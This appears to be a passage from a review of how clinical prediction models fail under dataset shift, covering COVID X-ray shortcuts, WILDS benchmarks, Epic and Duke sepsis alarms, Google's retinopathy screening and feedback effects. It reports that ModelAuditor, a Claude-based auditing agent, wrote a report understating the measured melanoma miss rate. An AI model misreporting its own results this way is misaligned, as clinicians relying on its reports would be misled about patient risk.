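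These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent". At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for care or only for research.

Later work supports the emphasis on how the data were gathered. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one known shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the data set contains that shortcut. The classifiers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result rules out only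 the shortcuts that the classifiers were built to detect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which offers free software for checking images before training, notes that the problem is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help.

### Tests with a held-out hospital or period

The X-ray studies looked for causes, while benchmarks fix one split of the data so that researchers can compare training methods on it. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten of these data sets, and its best-known medical one is Camelyon17. The task is to detect whether the centre of a small microscope image of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan the tissue.

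*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a training set of 302,436 patches from three hospitals and a test set of 85,054 patches from another hospital. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Models trained in the ordinary way averaged 93.2% accuracy at the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new one.

The size of that gap is uncertain. The 85,054 patches come from only ten slides at one hospital, so they are weak evidence of how results vary between hospitals. The familiar-hospital patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which probably inflates the 93.2% figure. The new hospital's slides may also be harder to read. *WILDS* recommends checking for this by training a model partly on data from the new setting. If that model does well there, the setting is not inherently harder. But the published comparison for Camelyon17 tests the familiar and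 new hospitals on different images, so it cannot rule out that the new hospital's slides are harder.

The benchmark also cannot show how often shifts do harm, because its designers chose data sets with large drops in performance. They left out several in which shifts made little difference, including a driving data set with changes of place, weather or time. In another data set they examined, on police stops in New York, accuracy differed greatly between racial groups, but training a model specifically on the worst-served groups did not help. The differences apparently came from noisier data rather than a shift.

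### Does training for robustness help?

*WILDS* compared ordinary training with three methods designed for shift. CORAL penalizes a network if the averages and correlations of its internal features differ between hospitals. IRM, a form of the causal invariance approach, penalizes features for which the best final decision rule differs between hospitals. Group DRO concentrates on whichever training hospital has the highest error.

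| Training method | Accuracy at the new hospital | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% | 6.4 |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 7.3 |
| IRM | 64.2% | 8.1 |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 7.7 |

None of the special methods beat ordinary training. Results varied so much between repeated runs of the same method that the table does not prove the special methods are worse either, except perhaps for CORAL. Three training hospitals may also be too few for a method to learn which features stay stable. The pattern was much the same across the other data sets, with the clear exception of a set of online comments, where the problem was poor accuracy on comments that mention particular groups of people. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 56% to 70%, still well below the average accuracy of 92%. It was trained on examples from every group, and a developer does not have such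 examples from a hospital that has not yet bought the tool.

Experiments on health records gave similar results. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift in clinical medicine*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) split intensive-care records by period. Models trained on patients from 2008–2010 did worse on later patients, especially in predicting sepsis, where the AUROC fell by up to 0.09. When the team trained models on 2008–2016 and tested them on 2017–2019, methods designed to find relations that hold across periods did not produce more robust models than ordinary training on the same years.

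A correction can also work on the developers' data and fail elsewhere. Image models can pick up a patient's age, sex or race and use it as a shortcut, which may make them miss disease more often in some groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied this in X-rays, skin images and eye images, including six chest X-ray data sets from around the world. Algorithms that correct for such shortcuts closed the gaps between groups on data like the training data. But the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at new sites, where models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer. A hospital therefore can't rely only on a developer's evidence that a tool treats groups equally.

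### Simulating shifts before release

Testing a model on data from a held-out hospital shows only how it performs at that hospital. An alternative is to alter the test images in ways that a new clinic might and see which changes affect performance. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, automated this with ModelAuditor, a program built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developer supplies a trained image model and some labeled images, and answers questions about where the model will be used. Two copies of Claude then debate which measures of accuracy to use and which alterations to apply, from a catalogue of 22 that includes dimmer light, blur, zoom and image compression. The program runs the tests on a sample of the images and writes a report with suggested remedies. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop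 and costs less than 50 cents.

In one trial, the user described a plan to run a prize-winning melanoma model on smartphone photographs from rural clinics. The audit found that modest changes in brightness reduced sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, that the model did best with centred, slightly enlarged lesions, and that it was overconfident. The model's AUROC fell by more than 15% on a separate set of images with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions. This fits the audit's warnings but does not confirm any particular one, because those images differed from the training set in many ways at once. The written report was less reliable than the measurements. It said that the model would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half.

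In the stronger test, Kuhn and Buettner checked whether the suggested remedies worked on real data. They retrained four standard networks on Camelyon17 with randomly altered copies of the training images (augmentation). They compared the alterations ModelAuditor recommended with AutoAugment, a generic recipe developed for everyday photographs, and with no augmentation. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, at the held-out hospital.

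| Network | No augmentation | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.05% | 91.81% | 95.28% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.49% | 93.45% | 94.88% |
| VGG-19 | 95.18% | 96.21% | 96.25% |
| ViT | 73.76% | 86.39% | 88.44% |

The tailored advice beat the generic recipe every time, but the generic recipe alone gave more than half of the improvement for every network. The choice of network mattered more than either. VGG-19, the oldest design of the four, did as well with no augmentation as ResNet-50 did after the full audit. All four networks scored above 98% on the in-distribution test, so a developer who looked only at that test would have had no reason to avoid the ViT, which was more than 20 points worse than VGG-19 at the new hospital.

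In one of the other two trials, the team trained networks on one large collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another. ModelAuditor's advice beat the generic recipe by less than one AUROC point for every network. In the other, the team trained on skin lesion images from Vienna and tested on images from an Australian practice. AutoAugment made three of the four networks worse than no augmentation, by as much as 11.5 points, while the tailored advice improved all four by between 0.2 and 4.9 points. The tailored advice may have helped here mainly by avoiding alterations that destroy useful information, such as the colour of a mole.

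Some of this success may depend on the shifts being familiar. Differences in staining between hospitals are a well-documented difficulty in Camelyon17, and a language model's training data may have included descriptions of them. The alterations in the catalogue also change only the pixels of an existing image, not which patients the clinic sees, how common the disease is or what doctors have already done, so the audit would not have revealed the prevalence shortcut in Zech's data or the chest tubes. Kuhn and Buettner accept that simulated shifts can never be exhaustive and that monitoring after release remains necessary.

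All these experiments are informative because the researchers controlled the conditions, and a working hospital lacks that control. Zech and colleagues could attribute the inflated score to prevalence because they had set the prevalence themselves and already had a label for every image. A hospital that installs a triage tool does not know in advance which change to look for, and it may learn the right answer weeks later or never. Its staff also act on the tool's output, which changes what happens to patients and therefore the later data. *WILDS* deliberately excludes such feedback, and no one in any of these experiments treated a patient differently because of a model's prediction.

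## Validation of alarms and triage models across hospitals

In 1961 Homer Warner and colleagues in Utah described a computer program that used Bayes' theorem to diagnose congenital heart disease. It is usually considered the first probabilistic diagnosis system. For each possible disease, the program multiplied how common the disease was by how often it produced each of the patient's findings, then ranked the diseases by the product. Those frequencies describe a particular group of patients and way of examining them, and the program did worse on data from other sites.

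External validation is the direct way to find such failures because it tests the finished model on another hospital's patients, equipment and working practices at once. The most thoroughly studied case is a sepsis alarm installed in hundreds of American hospitals.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a penalized logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of items from the record, fitted with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic fitted the weights on pooled records from three health care organizations. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert, and Epic suggested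 a value between 5 and 8.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine and got 0.63. At an alert threshold of six, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. The 33% it caught is not much better than the 18% that random alerts at the same rate would have caught. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert might have helped one patient for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

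In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently. It had also timed the onset of sepsis by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained on that target learns to predict when a doctor will recognize sepsis, and the cases that doctors miss are not labeled as sepsis in the training data.

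Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. The Michigan team had used a different definition of sepsis, closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and had left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects the new definition and stricter timing as well as the new hospital.

### Before and after the doctor suspects sepsis

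Kamran and colleagues isolated the effect of timing in 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital by keeping the model and the patients fixed and changing only which scores counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

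A sign of treatment here means an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Before the first such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, and so did about 5% of those it flagged, so an alert at that stage carried no information. The result in the top row is higher than any Epic published. Timing alone could therefore explain the whole gap between Michigan's result and Epic's, without any shift in the patients.

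The model's inputs include antibiotics, and Kamran and colleagues think this contributed. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), their co-author Jenna Wiens said she suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". This resembles the alarm imagined earlier, which responds to a doctor's order for a blood test. Shah and colleagues would probably call Epic's case a faulty specification rather than goal misgeneralization, because Epic built clinicians' actions into the target.

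The test does not completely isolate the effect of doctors' orders, because the record contains less of everything early in a stay. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria for sepsis. To allow for this, the team built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this comparison, more than half of the decline in Epic's model came from the sparser record and the harder task, and the rest came from reliance on what doctors had already done.

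### Results at other hospitals

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. The model caught 14.7% of cases within its six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alert was live during the study, so it may have prompted some of the antibiotic and culture orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

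*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) summarizes a larger comparison, covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of admissions) and 0.72 at the two with the least (between 4% and 5%).

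Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with the two from Michigan and obtained an AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The Michigan studies cover overlapping dates, so the analysis probably counts some patients twice. The interval also describes only the average AUROC across hospitals, which is a bigger problem for anyone choosing a tool. The eleven results vary so much that a rough calculation puts the AUROC at the next hospital anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8.

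The Epic Deterioration Index, a tool from the same company that predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, held up better on average. Its pooled AUROC was 0.79 across 15 sites and patient groups, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests, though individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The average may have held up because staff record these events when they happen, whereas sepsis has to be inferred from the record.

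### Version 2 and the threshold that does not travel

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which combines many small decision trees and can be tuned on a hospital's own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had each tuned it beforehand. To compare the sites fairly, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

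| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 clearly improved on version 1, with a higher AUROC at every site. Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicion. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03.

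The third row shows a problem with copying another hospital's threshold. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer, if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. Using Michigan's threshold of 14 at Emory would have given staff there many more false alarms.

A model can rank patients well at two hospitals and still have different sensitivity at the same threshold, because sensitivity depends on the scores themselves, not just their order. Suppose every patient would score half as high at the second hospital as at the first. The AUROC would be unchanged. But if 60% of cases score above 30 at the first hospital, 60% score above 15 at the second, and a threshold of 30 there catches only the cases that would have scored above 60 at the first.

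Version 2's score is not a probability, so a score of 30 can mean different levels of risk at different hospitals. If the score were a well-calibrated probability, a threshold of 10% would represent the same trade-off everywhere, although the sensitivity and the number of alerts could still differ.

Local tuning may have widened the spread, since each health system effectively used a slightly different model. But it can't fully explain the spread, because the best threshold also varies within one system. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a single tuned copy of version 2 silently across the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in New England. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

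As the table's last row shows, MetroHealth had the best ranking of the four, but its alarms were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

Hospital routine also affected the results. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic before then. This removed 9.8% of septic encounters at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. These patients were already septic soon after arrival, so they are among the most important for triage, and whether the tool can give them a useful score depends on how quickly the laboratory works.

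### Per patient or per prediction

A sepsis alarm may score the same patient hundreds of times, so its performance can be measured per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where an untuned copy of version 2 was running as a silent trial. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

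For the per-patient figure, Tuttle and colleagues counted each hospitalization once, using a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and any other patient's highest score during the whole stay. The figure shows whether patients who develop sepsis reach higher scores beforehand than other patients ever do. A hospital might want to know this if it used the score to list patients to watch.

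The team calculated the per-prediction figure by taking, for each hour of a stay, the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. This tests whether a nurse can tell from the current score that the patient will soon become septic, which is closer to the decision they have to make when an alert appears. At a threshold of 25, there were six false alerts for every true one when counted per patient, and 24 when counted per prediction.

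Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. If a patient sets off a false alarm on Monday and becomes septic on Friday, the method does not count the false alarm. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had little time to give them a high score.

The figure of 0.62 is an average of separate results for each hour after admission, so it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Wong and colleagues pooled the scores from all hours and obtained between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Most sepsis begins early, and scores tend to be high early, so a pooled figure can partly reflect how well the scores separate the first hours of a stay from later ones. The two studies' per-prediction results are therefore not directly comparable.

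Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53. They attribute this to early false alarms, which can silence later correct ones.

### Sepsis Watch

Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina trained a neural network called Sepsis Watch on patients from 2014 and 2015, and Duke has used it since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

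Even the threshold worked reasonably well across the four Ohio departments in the preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*. Set at 0.6 for all four, it gave sensitivities between 82% and 91%. The positive predictive value was about 18% or 19% at three of them and 13% at the fourth, a standalone department where only 1% of patients had sepsis, even though that department had the highest AUROC.

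One likely reason this model performed well at other hospitals when Epic's first version did not is that its task stayed the same. Valan and colleagues used an existing definition of sepsis, based on vital signs, laboratory results and a blood culture order, and applied it by the same rules at every site. Epic had trained version 1 on billing codes, and outside researchers then evaluated it against other definitions.

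The Ohio test also took place in an easier setting, since it covered only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 of Epic's model also did best in the emergency department, with a per-prediction AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) describes a similar contrast within one hospital, where 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Significance depends partly on how many patients each department has, so those percentages may exaggerate the difference. The Duke team cautioned in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical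 Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) that its work did not show how well Sepsis Watch would do outside the emergency department.

The result warrants some caution because all four departments belong to one health system and several of the researchers had helped to build the model. The preprint gives the original AUROC at Duke as 0.882 in one place and 0.83 in another, so the size of any change is unclear, though the AUROC does not appear to have fallen from either figure. Valan and colleagues also did not report results using only the scores from before doctors acted, a check on which Epic's first version did badly. That check would be worth doing because their definition includes blood culture orders and the model's inputs include medications.

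### Triage models in emergency departments

Sepsis alarms screen for one condition, while a general triage model has to identify any patient who may deteriorate. Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of such models in adult emergency departments, with critical care or deterioration as the outcome, and found an AUROC of 0.874. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should fall, was 0.803 to 0.922. In four studies that compared an AI-assisted model with conventional triage on the same patients, the AI-assisted model's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

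These results are good, but they include little testing at outside hospitals. The interval therefore shows how much results vary across models and places together, and does not predict how a model from one city will perform at a hospital in another. Evidence from Epic's tools suggests that performance could vary more widely in that case.

Ashour and El-Banna also projected that AI-assisted triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. These figures come from scenarios with assumed prevalences and thresholds. Results from the four health systems with Epic's second version showed that a hospital cannot take its threshold from someone else's study.

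### What a difference between sites can mean

A model's AUROC may be higher in Cleveland (0.92) than in Michigan (0.82) because the mix of patients differs, not because the model works better on Cleveland's patients. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure was higher because 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and patients with minor problems, such as a sprained wrist, are easy to tell from septic ones. By triage level, the AUROC was 0.95 among less urgent patients and 0.74 among those whom nurses had judged to need immediate care.

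A hospital that sees many minor cases therefore tends to report a higher AUROC, even if the model is no better at judging any particular kind of patient. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median stay was about five hours at MetroHealth and Emory, which had the highest AUROCs, and about a day or more at Michigan and Oregon. The researchers also suggest other explanations, including sicker patients at the two specialist centres and more sepsis that began during the stay, which is harder to predict. These factors vary together across the sites, and four sites are too few to separate their effects.

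The definition of sepsis affects measured performance about as much as the choice of hospital does. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. That spread of 0.09 is nearly as large as the 0.10 between the four health systems. The number of patients classified as septic also differed, at 2,366 under Medicare's definition and 5,832 under Sepsis-3.

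The definition of sepsis also determines the point from which researchers measure early warning. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, version 2's median warning came only 1.9 hours before that point, so an alarm that counts as early in a validation study may come after the clinicians who receive it would have started antibiotics.

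Sepsis-3, as these studies compute it from records, also requires an order for a culture and antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis but no doctor ever suspects it, these studies count that patient as a non-case. The validation would then count a tool's alert for that patient as false, even though the tool is meant to find patients whose sepsis doctors have missed.

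## How shift in clinics differs from shift in the laboratory

A validation study tests a finished model on a fixed set of records. While a hospital uses the model, patients, equipment and care practices keep changing, partly because staff act on the model's output. Field studies and long-term records of these tools are scarcer and messier than laboratory results, but they show problems that laboratory experiments could not have produced.

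### Several changes at once

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from its first Epic Sepsis Model. Nurses had reported that the number of alerts felt "untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues blame the pandemic, which they say changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis (*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). This would be concept shift, because the same temperature would indicate a different risk of sepsis than before.

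Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted how many patients set off an alert on an average day. In the three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients did, or 9%. In the three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the alert rate only to 14%, which is less than half of the rise.

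The remaining rise does not show that the model had become less accurate, because the team did not check whether the alerts were correct. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of admissions with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals. An alert for one of these patients could be correct but unhelpful, because many hospitals respond to sepsis alerts on the assumption that the infection is bacterial. Finlayson's letter calls the Michigan alerts "spurious", but a count of alerts cannot establish that. Karandeep Singh co-wrote both papers, and the later one says only that the increase could have resulted from dataset shift.

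Most of the causes of shift that Finlayson and colleagues list are harder to notice than the pandemic, and they arise for reasons unrelated to the model. The causes fall into three groups: changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. A routine update to the record software may redefine a variable that the model uses. A laboratory may adopt a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, so that a detectable level no longer means what it did before. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that change in Toronto. An urban hospital may buy rural practices. Insurers may pay more for treating sepsis, after which doctors record it more often. When a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may ask for the same test.

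Another example is a new order set, a bundle of tests that a doctor can request together. It changes which results a patient has on file and when. This should matter especially for the first Epic model, whose inputs probably reflect what clinicians already suspect, as the University of Michigan reported. The letter does not estimate how often any of these changes happens or how much harm it does.

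When several factors change together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a drop in performance. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a tool installed at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. Its F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that lies closer to the lower of the two, fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at the hospital. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set but only 27.9% of the hospital's test set, and F1 falls as prevalence falls, even if the tool reads normal and abnormal images as accurately as before. If sensitivity and specificity had both stayed at 84%, the change in prevalence alone would have lowered F1 to about 0.74, roughly half of the observed fall.

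The other half has too many possible causes to single one out. The scanners and the mix of diseases differed, and the hospital's radiologists had clinical information that the tool lacked. Many of the images the tool missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training examples.

### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

Clinics can differ from the laboratory in how staff work as well as in which patients they see. The best-known case concerns Google's tool for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), and the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of these patients every year.

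Before the tool arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere. They emailed normal-looking ones in batches covering several weeks, and the process could take up to ten weeks. They sometimes sent worrying ones by instant message, hoping for a faster reply. Most nurses felt able to tell that an eye was abnormal, but not how severe the disease was. Google's tool identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

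*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they watched screenings and interviewed staff.

Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, designed it to reject images below a certain quality. Designers usually regard this kind of deferral as the safe choice. But the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or with a job that was difficult to leave. The rejections frustrated nurses, especially when they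 could see no disease in the photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could cause them hardship.

The internet connection was another problem because the system had to upload every image for analysis. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

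Measuring accuracy only on graded images would reveal none of this. The tool's earlier test had used only gradable photographs from the Thai screening programme. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a scoping review in which nearly 31 studies of AI eye screening also left ungradable images out of their results.

The team's solution was to change the procedure and leave the model as it was. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient. The tool also let nurses identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Several nurses hoped it would back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss. One nurse had screened 1,000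 patients on her own, and Beede called her "unstoppable" with the tool.

Later studies suggest that the tool still read images accurately in clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the tool's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked each image, and the specificities were almost identical. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients because of eye disease, poor vision or ungradable images.

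In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on that study, Yuan and Lee (2022) object that its practical benefits are "implied but unproven". One of these is that patients who get an immediate result might be more likely to attend a follow-up appointment. The review of follow-up appointments has since found that AI screening improves attendance, but the studies it covers lacked data on ungradable images, so they provide little evidence about the patients whose images caused the trouble in Thailand.

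The same tool has now screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had ophthalmologists grade a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites. Sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The tool graded four of the severe cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral, so it missed none of the 146 outright. With that number of cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The study also excluded images on which the three graders could not agree, which were probably harder than average.

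Rejected images remained a problem. The tool called 20.9% of the Indian images ungradable, close to the Thai rate, while the ophthalmologists rejected only 13.1%. In the sample, the tool found 947 images too poor to grade and graded 674 as showing moderate or worse retinopathy, so poor image quality was a more common reason for referral than retinopathy. Brant and colleagues note that an institution could in principle adjust the quality threshold, but the tool would then grade photographs it is more likely to get wrong.

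These results come from one well-studied product. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that specificity ranged from 14% to 96% among several systems compared in India. Google plans to support about a million more screenings in Thailand over ten years, according to Google Thailand's *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (2025).

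### When staff act on the prediction

A clinical tool is supposed to change what happens to patients, and when it does, the later data become misleading.

Suppose a tool flags 100 of every 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40% of the flagged patients and 2% of the others would deteriorate. The hospital first runs the tool as a silent trial, then shows the alerts to staff, who treat every flagged patient early. The treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among flagged patients.

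| | Silent trial | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The tool has spared 20 patients, but every measure of its accuracy has worsened. It also looks badly calibrated, because it predicts a 40% risk for patients of whom only 20% deteriorate. An analyst who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the patients had changed, or that the hospital should withdraw the tool.

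Retraining could do harm here. A new model fitted to the second year's records would estimate a 20% risk for patients of this kind. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, the new model would no longer flag them, staff would stop treating them early, and 40 would deteriorate again. Adding treatment to the model's inputs helps only if the model can separate the effect of treatment from the reasons doctors gave it. Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback with intensive-care records and found that models could lose accuracy when retrained on data collected while an earlier model was in use.

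Feedback can also make a harmful tool look accurate. A tool used to ration intensive care might give 100 patients a 90% chance of dying, when only 50 of them would die with intensive care. If staff believe the prediction and withhold the care, 90 die, which matches the prediction exactly. If 5% of the other 900 patients die either way, the AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.83, even though 40 more patients die because of the tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such predictions harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. They also point out a difficulty for monitoring, which is that if a model is well calibrated both before and after staff start to act on it, acting on it has not changed the outcomes it predicts.

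When a triage tool wrongly rates a patient as non-urgent, the patient's record may either reveal the mistake or hide it. If the patient gets worse in the waiting room, the record will show the mistake. But if staff order fewer tests for patients with a low rating, they may never find the disease, and the record will then match the tool's rating.

Screening can gradually change the data. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* (Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2020) compared two consecutive rounds of screening in Thailand. Brant and colleagues quote its figures for sensitivity for sight-threatening disease as 95.0% in the first round and 90.1% in the second. The first round may have found the more obvious cases and left newer, fainter ones for the second, though chance could also explain the difference.

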